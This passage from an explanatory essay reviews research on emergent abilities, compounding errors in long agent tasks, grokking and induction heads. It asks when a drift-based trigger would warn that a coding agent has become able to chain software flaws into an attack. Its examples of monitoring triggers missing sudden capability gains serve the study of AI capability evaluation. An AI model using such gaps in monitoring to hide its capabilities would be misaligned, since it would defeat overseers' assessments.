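The difficulty of a step can also change as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The models also made more errors when the experimenters planted mistakes in their earlier answers. This effect makes recovery from an error less likely, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless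 run, which contains no earlier errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so for these models pᵏ would overestimate success on long tasks.

A good fit to the formula is weak evidence that its assumptions hold. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly small or old by current standards, on synthetic tasks of different lengths. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, the share of steps done correctly fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, whereas geometric decay assumes a constant success rate per step.

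*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied a similar model to METR's data on longer software and research tasks, using the time a human would need in place of the number of steps. A constant risk of failure per minute fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. If that model is right, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls as a task proceeds. But Zhao proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same overall curve. Zhao also found that asking two openly available models for twice as many steps lowered their accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

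Error correction changes the result most. Suppose an agent fails a step with probability e, notices a share d of its failures, and retries each of those once. The error rate that remains is

e(1 − d) + e × d × e

With e at 10% and d at 90%, this comes to 1.9%. The agent's chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 38%, although its first attempts are no better than before. A probe that scored only first attempts at single steps would show no change. If the agent had learned from its own notes to check its work, the operator could miss the improvement completely.

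*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes markedly better than older ones, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. Sinha and colleagues found that models trained to reason in writing before answering were not affected by their earlier errors. Such reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100.

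Voting is another form of correction. Suppose an agent samples answers to each step until one answer is three votes ahead, and each vote is right 90% of the time. Even if all the wrong votes agree, the agent settles on the right answer about 99.9% of the time, using just under four votes per step on average. It then has a 93% chance of completing 50 steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses this method on a far larger scale. A wide enough lead makes a flawless run of a million steps likely, even when the underlying error rate is close to one in ten. The votes must be independent, though, because if the model misreads a step the same way every time, extra votes will confirm the mistake.

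### When only complete success counts

Wei replied to the mirage argument in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei argued that people want an exact match for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would be weak evidence of whether the model can add. Changing the scoring method smooths the curve, but the larger model can still do something useful that the smaller one could not.

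The same reasoning applies to many dangerous tasks. An attack that gets 48 of 50 steps right may not get into the system at all, so the all-or-nothing score can be the better measure of harm. This depends on who is using the agent. An expert could supply the two missing steps, so the danger would begin before the score rises. An attacker who can try ten times without being caught also needs less reliability. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of the ten succeeds 57% of the time.

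Wei accepted that improvement might look continuous if researchers trained models at every size. But developers train only a few sizes, and extrapolating from the flat scores of small models does not show where scores will start to rise. Wei wrote that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, whereas there were abilities that nobody could predict from models with half the compute.

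The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted more of the mirage argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a December 2023 post on Windows on Theory. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they approach one metre. In an invented example where jump heights have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, raising the average from 90 to 95, 100 and then 105 centimetres raises the chance of clearing the hurdle from 2% to 16%, 50% and then 84%.

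A coach training someone to clear a hurdle knows to measure the height of their jumps. Barak objects that many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, require success at several smaller tasks, and researchers may not know what these are until a model has solved the whole task. Even if they could forecast a model's loss perfectly, they might not be able to tell which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

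Barak's objection is more serious than Wei's for a trigger that watches for gradual change. Wei's point about exact answers concerns which capability matters, so an operator could accept it and still watch a smoother score for warning. Barak questions whether the operator can find that score in time. Schaeffer and colleagues could count wrong digits because everyone already knew how addition breaks down into digits, but nobody has a comparable breakdown of a novel attack that no model has carried out.

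### From a smooth curve to a warning

Schaeffer makes the strongest version of the mirage argument in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments support only the weaker claim that some sharp rises hid gradual progress, which a suitable score would have revealed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objects that the study does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

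Wei and colleagues had already found that gradual progress on six BIG-bench tasks did not give a usable warning. They measured loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. Loss improved with size even among models whose accuracy was no better than chance, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which accuracy would start to rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models also assigned higher average log-probabilities to the wrong answers, because their probabilities were less extreme. The log-probabilities for right and wrong answers separated only around the size at which accuracy rose. An operator watching the loss would have seen steady improvement long before the model became any better at choosing the right answer.

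The opposite problem arises when a smooth score moves too little. Suppose the company with the coding agent tracks the share of individual attack steps that the agent gets right, and orders a full assessment after a rise of 10 percentage points. That share rises from 90% to 98.75% between the first and last rows of the table, so the trigger does not fire, even though the chance of completing a 50-step attack has risen from 0.5% to 53%. If the company instead ordered an assessment whenever the error rate halved, the trigger would fire three times.

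To set a sensible margin, the company would still need to know how many steps the attack takes and how well the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps already completes a five-step attack 59% of the time. If the attack takes 50 steps, the same success rate leaves time for several more assessments, unless the agent learns to check its work.

All of this assumes that the underlying progress is smooth. Wei found tasks on which even loss changed abruptly, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but leave others.

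## Which jumps remain when the scoring is continuous?

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists four tasks on which Wei and colleagues' curves stayed sharp even when answers could earn partial credit: modular arithmetic, questions about the chemical elements, transcription into the phonetic alphabet, and translation from French to English. But those curves have few points, and neighbouring models differ greatly in size. Later researchers trained many more models or followed single models through training.

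A continuous metric has no cutoff, so a tiny change in the model's probabilities changes the metric only slightly, but the metric can still rise steeply. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and training steadily raises z, the model's internal score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. The probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As z goes from −6 to −4, −2, 0 and 2, this probability goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, 12%, 50% and 88%. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, goes from 6.0 to 4.0, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The first step adds less than two percentage points to the probability but cuts the loss by a third. One continuous metric may therefore jump while another changes steadily.

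### Improvement that starts late

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve sets of tasks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and grade-school maths problems in both languages), all three models did no better than guessing until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

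Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous metrics to check whether all-or-nothing scoring was responsible for the jumps. The probability of the correct option began to improve only at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement was not progress on the task. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors on all four answer options. If the right answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models did not reach that until the loss had fallen far enough.

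The same argument weakens one of the results behind the mirage explanation, in which jumps on LaMDA tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated the score that random guessing would get on four of those tasks and found that only the largest model beat it. They had to assume that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If they are right, the smaller models had mostly become less overconfident, and the smooth curve was little evidence that they were learning the tasks.

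Exam scores in this study stayed flat until the loss passed 2.2, then climbed gradually, so *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* overstates the case when it counts the study as evidence that jumps survive smoother metrics. An operator tracking the scores with a drift-based trigger could not have forecast the improvement from the flat part of the curve, but would have seen it begin and could have ordered a full assessment while it continued. Other developers cannot use the 2.2 figure, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

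Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* summarises, found a sharper transition in how models memorise facts. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after thousands of repetitions of each fact. A similar transition appeared with model size, and both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out text, a continuous measure. If fine-tuning works the same way, what a coding agent learns in a week could depend sharply on how much of that week's work concerns security.

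### The same recipe with two outcomes

Researchers usually train one model at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of very small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. For one task, addition, they trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

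At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving the longer sums and others failing at most of them. A curve drawn from one run per size could therefore look smooth or sudden, depending on which runs it included. On a second task, counting, one seed's scores jumped while another's rose almost in a straight line.

The first scores gave credit only for completely correct answers, so Zhao and colleagues also devised a continuous equivalent. For each test example, they took the loss on every token of the answer and kept only the largest. They then averaged these over all the examples:

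error = average over examples of max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ), where Lᵢ = −ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token at position i, assuming all earlier tokens are correct. Suppose an answer has 40 digits, and the model assigns the correct digit a probability of 99% in the first 39 places and 5% in the last. The average loss is only 0.08, which looks nearly perfect, although the model will almost certainly get the sum wrong. The largest loss is 3.0, because one weak digit is enough to keep it high. This metric has no cutoff, so if the probability for the last digit rises gradually to 50%, the largest loss falls gradually to 0.7.

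The two clusters remained under this metric, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them. The average over all runs was much smoother than the typical run. A made-up example shows why. Suppose runs that learn a skill score 90%, runs that don't score 5%, and a larger share of runs succeed at each size:

| Model size | Share of runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
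| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 31% | 5% |
| Third | 45% | 43% | 5% |
| Fourth | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises steadily, but no run scores 43%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 35% chance of seeing the first three fail. The fourth model is then more likely than not to succeed, although the developer could not tell this from the first three scores.

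Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in the addition task. The most common accuracy across runs jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs first appeared. Some minimum size seems necessary, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

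An average over seeds is smooth only if the chance of success changes gradually, and in another of their experiments it did not. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training examples for this task fitted both the real grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order, and only the test distinguished them. When 10% of the sentences in a certain part of the training data favoured the real rule, average test accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, though some runs still followed the shortcut and scored 0%. Monitoring a metric based on the training questions could not have distinguished the models that learned the rule from those that learned the shortcut.

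The researchers also tested a real language model, Qwen2.5. Training it from scratch eighty times would have cost too much, so for each mixture of news and MMLU questions, they took eighty copies, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and trained the copies further on that mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not give answers in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all eighty scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed less MMLU data, and at 10% none of its copies scored near zero.

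The clusters in the smaller version at 10% also appeared in the loss on the test answers, and a statistical test ruled out a single peak. At 5%, this loss showed clusters that accuracy did not. But the loss on the training data formed one smooth peak across the eighty copies, so an operator watching only training loss could not have told which cluster a copy was in.

Much of this split is about whether a copy answers in the right format. A copy that scores 25% may know no more than one that scores zero, and may just be guessing in that format. The original Qwen2.5 could already answer many MMLU questions, so the experiment shows models recovering an ability more than acquiring one. It is good evidence that random differences can divide real language models into clusters, but much weaker evidence that models gain new knowledge suddenly.

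If a company replaces the model underneath its agent, the new model may therefore have a skill that the old one happened to lack. But the clusters consist of separately trained models, so they do not show that any one model's ability changed suddenly during training.

### Leaps within one training run

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed individual models through training. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models published with checkpoints (copies saved during training), and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In the main task, a model saw a string of characters, then the same string again without its last character, and had to supply that character. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the correct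 token the highest probability.

All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied widely between seeds. In the training runs the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. They saw the same on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence referred to.

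They traced the leap to the models' attention heads, the components that control how much the model draws on each earlier token. They ran the same text through the checkpoints just before and just after the leap, then transplanted attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing the earlier one's weights. Transplanting the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the gain. The earlier model could therefore already do most of the task, but was drawing on the wrong tokens. The repetition task required two kinds of head at once, one that attended to the previous token and one that copied, so learning only one would have raised the score very little.

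How abrupt these leaps look depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. After the first 512 training steps, Pythia's checkpoints are almost all 1,000 steps apart. That is less than 1% of the 143,000-step run, but about 2 billion tokens of text. A skill that grew steadily over 800 steps could look just like one that appeared in ten. If the company with the coding agent fine-tuned it on 20 million tokens a week, it would take almost two years to cover the amount of text between two Pythia checkpoints. The comparison is rough, since training on examples of one skill can teach it much faster than general text does. Early progress is also hard to see in probabilities, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% would barely show on an ordinary graph.

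An experiment with artificial data avoids some of these problems. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer network to take 16 random bits and produce 16 more. Each output depended on whether the number of ones in three particular input positions was odd or even, and the network had to discover which positions mattered. They measured loss, which would reveal progress even at very low probabilities. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped sharply. Each drop came from the network learning the rule for a single output, and one took place between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

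A second artificial task showed that longer inputs can make learning more abrupt. The network had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's next state depended only on itself and its two neighbours. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with longer rows it stayed flat for longer before dropping, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the right cells, it learned almost at once even with 512, because the rule was no harder in a long row and only the relevant cells were harder to find. An agent looking for related flaws in a large program also has to pick out a few relevant lines from many, but it is unknown whether it learns to do so as abruptly.

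Other researchers had already seen a continuous metric change suddenly when induction heads form. These heads copy patterns from earlier in a text, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they form abruptly around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. However, these are all simple skills, and Baherwani and colleagues worked only with models far smaller than today's. They leave open whether more complex abilities arrive in the same way.

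### Thousands of models without a sharp transition

A much larger dataset seems to show the opposite. Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024), in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, analysed 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. The models ranged from 10 million to 180 billion parameters, and the six benchmarks included MMLU, grade-school maths and common-sense reasoning. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted a flexible curve to score against size, allowing for differences between model designs.

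None of the curves stayed flat for a long stretch and then rose suddenly. The curves for maths and for one test of common sense were nearly straight, while several others rose and fell in waves, particularly above about 7 billion parameters. On a test of truthfulness, the largest models did worse than the smallest.

Sun and Wang (2025) later added 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. On three of the harder ones, scores fell beyond about 84 billion parameters. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

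The scores in these studies are mostly ordinary accuracies, and none are continuous. Schaeffer and colleagues blamed this kind of scoring for apparent jumps, but the scores here still showed no sharp transition. A model's score on a whole benchmark can therefore change gradually even when each question is marked only right or wrong.

But the method could easily have missed jumps. It fits a smooth curve, so a sudden jump would look like a gradual rise. It also compares models by size, although different families can acquire the same ability at very different sizes. Du and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. A curve fitted across many such families can rise gradually even if each family improves suddenly.

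Sun and colleagues report that MMLU scores did not increase until about 1.3 billion parameters. This fits the bend that Du and colleagues found, though Sun and colleagues still class the MMLU curve as having no flat stage. There is also little data on large models, because four-fifths of the 1,186 models had fewer than 13 billion parameters. Nearly two-thirds were fine-tuned versions of other models, so there were far fewer independent training runs than models.

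The benchmarks are also old. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its tests did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities on which newer models were improving. An attack on software would need those abilities. Even so, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that later open models mostly stayed within performance limits estimated from the leaderboard, except on its hardest mathematics problems, where several went well beyond the limit.

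### How averaging hides jumps

Smooth benchmark scores are compatible with sudden gains in skills if the scores blend those gains together, as training loss does. Suppose a benchmark tests 50 skills equally, and a model's accuracy on each goes from 25% to 90% in a single jump. Each jump raises the overall score by only 1.3 points. If the jumps come at different times, the score climbs gradually from 25% to 90%.

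The Pythia experiments show a small version of this. Baherwani and colleagues tracked single examples partly because different examples of the same copying task became solvable at different points in training. The heads that mattered for one example overlapped with those for another almost five times as much as chance would predict, but an average over many examples would still have risen more gradually than any one of them did.

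The artificial task with 16 outputs shows the same thing. Its overall loss fell in visible steps because there were only 16 rules to learn. Michaud and colleagues' "quantization model" applies the same idea to language models, which may learn thousands of skills. Baherwani and colleagues' findings support this model.

This explanation is plausible, but the leaderboard studies cannot confirm it, because overall scores would also be smooth if every skill improved gradually. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require measuring individual skills at closely spaced checkpoints during the training of much larger models.

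Averaging can also create a jump. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first worsened and then improved, while performance on easy ones improved, worsened and then improved again. The two patterns at first cancelled out, and Wu and Lo found that overall performance took off when the easy questions started to improve again. Plotting the two groups separately would have shown movement while the average was flat. Suppose, for example, that accuracy over four model sizes is 40%, 46%, 40% and 60% on the easy half and 30%, 24%, 30% and 36% on the hard half. The average is 35% at the first three sizes and 48% at the fourth.

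The coding agent's weekly probe is also an average. Suppose its 100 programs cover 20 kinds of flaw, with five programs for each. If the agent suddenly learns to find one kind that it always missed, the score rises by 5 points, which is half the rise needed to fire the trigger. Now suppose an attack requires four such skills. If the agent acquires all four in different months after the last full assessment, the trigger fires at the second. But if it already had three of them at that assessment, the fourth adds only 5 points, and the attack becomes possible without the trigger firing.

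## What builds up inside a network before it suddenly generalises?

Most of the metrics discussed so far measure a model's outputs. Researchers can also look inside a network as it trains, and in some small networks they have found a skill developing long before any test score changed. The best-studied case is grokking, in which a network suddenly succeeds on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

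### How grokking looks from outside

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave small networks tables of sums with some answers missing. The sums used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so a network could learn how the numbers relate only from the table.

In the best-known run, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) with about 400,000 weights learned division modulo 97 from half of the entries in the division table. It got nearly all of these training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right.

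A continuous metric would not have given an earlier warning. The loss on unseen examples rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, and only then began to fall for good. Anyone watching it would have thought the network was getting worse at the task.

Power and colleagues chose settings for this run that made the delay especially long. In most of their other experiments they used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and helped the networks generalise from less data. The delay also depended on how much of the table was used for training. For another operation, with 25–30% of the table used, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the delay five to eight times as long. With much more data, the training and test scores rose more or less together.

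For some operations, the networks never generalised within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. A network with a perfect training score and a poor test score may therefore be about to grok, or may never grok. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that the usual training metrics cannot distinguish these cases.

### The algorithm inside a grokked network

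In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples).

The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle, as if on a clock face with 113 hours. To add a and b, it does the following:

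1. It converts each number into an angle, by taking the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle. For the cosine, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With k = 1, the wrong answers on either side of the right one would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network avoided this problem by adding up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

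Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five improved the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

They then built two progress measures, which are numbers calculated from a network's internal workings that change steadily as a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output, so it shows how well the adding circuit works alone. (A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation.) Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with those five frequencies removed, and it shows how well the network could do from memory. Applied to saved copies of the network, the two measures divided training into three phases:

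| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The circuit formed over about 8,000 epochs, while the test loss barely moved. The network still relied partly on memorised answers, which did not help with pairs it had not seen. Because the circuit could solve the task with smaller weights, weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped during this removal, when the circuit already worked. A drift-based trigger set on restricted loss could have fired thousands of epochs before the jump, whereas one set on test accuracy could only have fired late.

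### Induction heads

Language models go through a similar change early in their training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for induction heads in 34 transformers throughout training. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds to each word a record of the word before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". The second, an induction head, depends on those records. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", the induction head uses them to find the word that followed the first "Mrs", which is "Dursley", and copies it.

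Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text helped models' predictions by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Within a narrow window it grew to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. The induction heads formed in the same window. The overall loss also briefly fell faster, which left a small bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Some predictions got worse, because a model that had just learned to copy now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

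The bump in the loss curve is visible only because copying helps predict so much ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues note that the bump from an ability such as arithmetic would be microscopic.

They also tested whether the earlier head mattered. One-layer models cannot form the pair, and they never showed the sudden improvement. The researchers then changed the design so that each token was automatically mixed with the one before it, which is what the previous-token head does. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced the benefit from earlier text. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is mainly that events happened at about the same time, as seen in as few as 15 saved copies per model.

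In a controlled setting, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found that a sudden fall in loss coincided with the formation of these circuits. But Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many heads each developed the behaviour gradually, and only their combined effect was abrupt. An operator measuring individual heads in those experiments would have seen steady progress.

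Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal model the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied similar delays on other simple tasks. While the loss was flat, the networks were slowly learning where to direct their attention, and their output tended to be repetitive. Early versions of two larger language models, Pythia and OLMo, showed the same repetition. People can detect repetition without understanding the mechanism, but they can't tell from it which skill will come next.

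### Is it a phase transition?

Researchers often call these changes "phase transitions", the physicists' term for events such as water boiling. Barez and colleagues use the term broadly, for any qualitative shift in a network's behaviour or internal workings, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. In physics it has a stricter meaning. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, because the quantities measured in a finite system usually change smoothly, however steeply. To qualify, a steep change must also become sharper as the system gets larger.

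Physicists also look for an order parameter, a number that is small in one phase and large in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends using a number that reflects the mechanism rather than using test accuracy. If only test accuracy changes, the supposed transition may be a property of the test.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. At a distinct point in training, its output changed from fragments to real words. Vocabulary statistics revealed this change but the ordinary loss curves did not, which is evidence that a well-chosen metric can detect changes that loss misses. However, results from one model size cannot show whether the change becomes sharper in larger models, so "phase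 transition" remains an analogy to physics here.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, ran the stricter test on modular addition. They kept the network the same and made the problem larger, by increasing the modulus p up to 397. Their order parameter measured how far the network's internal activity was concentrated in its five strongest patterns:

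m = ln(share of variation in the top five patterns / share in all the others)

The study trained 50 networks for each combination of p and the share of the table used for training. m rose when that share was around 40%, and the rise was steeper for larger p. Differences between networks trained from different random seeds also peaked near this share, and the peak kept growing with p, whereas it would have levelled off if the change were gradual.

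The analogy with physics therefore has support for this one task, although Bi and colleagues compared their results with only one simple model of gradual change. They could not establish whether the transition is first-order or continuous. In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps from one value to another, whereas in a continuous transition it grows from zero and fluctuations increase as the transition approaches. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that the transition is first-order.

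Growing fluctuations could in principle serve as a warning, but Bi and colleagues measured them by comparing 50 networks, and an operator usually has only one system. Their transition also depends on the amount of training data, and they measured each network at the end of its training, so the result suggests how much data a network needs to generalise but not when the jump will come within a single run. It could still matter when an operator retrains a system on a growing collection of examples, since one more batch might be enough for the system to generalise.

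### Who could have seen it coming?

Hidden progress is useful as a warning only if someone knows what to measure. Nanda and colleagues designed restricted loss around five frequencies they had found in the finished network, then applied it to earlier copies, so nobody could have calculated it in that form during the original run. They acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on one task. The measures changed fairly smoothly before the jump but could not predict when it would come.

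The measures do not transfer easily even to similar tasks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce different circuits for the same addition task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one measure of a network's frequencies tracked progress on modular addition, but multiplication needed a different measure.

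*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports a case in which a known measure, restricted loss, gave almost no warning. The network had to decide whether two numbers had the same parity, meaning both odd or both even. In an example run, its test accuracy stayed at chance for thousands of epochs after it had fitted its training examples. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. An operator checking every 100 epochs would have missed that warning half the time.

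The overall size of a network's weights is easier to monitor, since calculating it requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It fell steadily in Nanda and colleagues' network while the circuit formed, but in Lin and Wang's runs it stayed within about 4% of its earlier value throughout the plateau, so a trigger based on it would probably have missed the coming jump.

Lin and Wang did find an earlier internal change. They briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different points in training and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the effects were erratic. From about epoch 5,000 in the example run, they became orderly, with larger increases bringing generalisation forward by more. The test score stayed at chance for thousands more epochs. But each measurement requires training a copy of the network until it generalises, and analysing that one run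 took 3,310 copies. An operator with enough compute to do this could instead train one copy ahead of the real system and see the jump directly.

The most practical candidate signal so far may be the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss changes when the weights move away from the path training follows. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* cites earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which curvature grew 10- to 1,000-fold, starting 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. Researchers can measure curvature without knowing the algorithm the network learns. It shares a weakness with most other candidates, though. Barez and colleagues find that researchers have identified nearly all such signals by looking back over completed runs.

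Suppose the company with the coding agent has an older model that can already chain software flaws into an attack. The company's researchers might find the circuit responsible and look for early signs of it in the new agent. This could work if the new agent learns the skill the same way. But it can't work for the first model to acquire the skill, because no earlier model has a finished circuit to study.

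### Does grokking happen in large language models?

A common objection is that grokking occurs only in artificial experiments. Those networks train on a small set of examples thousands of times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text about once. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that in large-scale training, test scores usually follow training scores closely. It adds that researchers produced grokking on other kinds of data by starting with much larger weights than usual. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and also eliminated it on the arithmetic-like tasks where it normally occurs.

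Other results support the view that the delay depends on the training settings. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a simple statistical method that penalises large weights, and that suitable settings remove it. In the modular arithmetic experiments in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025), a tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the delay from about 157,000 steps to 25,000. Long training does not guarantee grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a small transformer that, after 1.5 million steps, scored about 98% on familiar kinds of sums but still 0% on the kind its developers had held back.

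The objection is right about the long delay, but it does not rule out sudden learning. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply partway through training. Induction heads also form abruptly in language models during ordinary training on large amounts of text.

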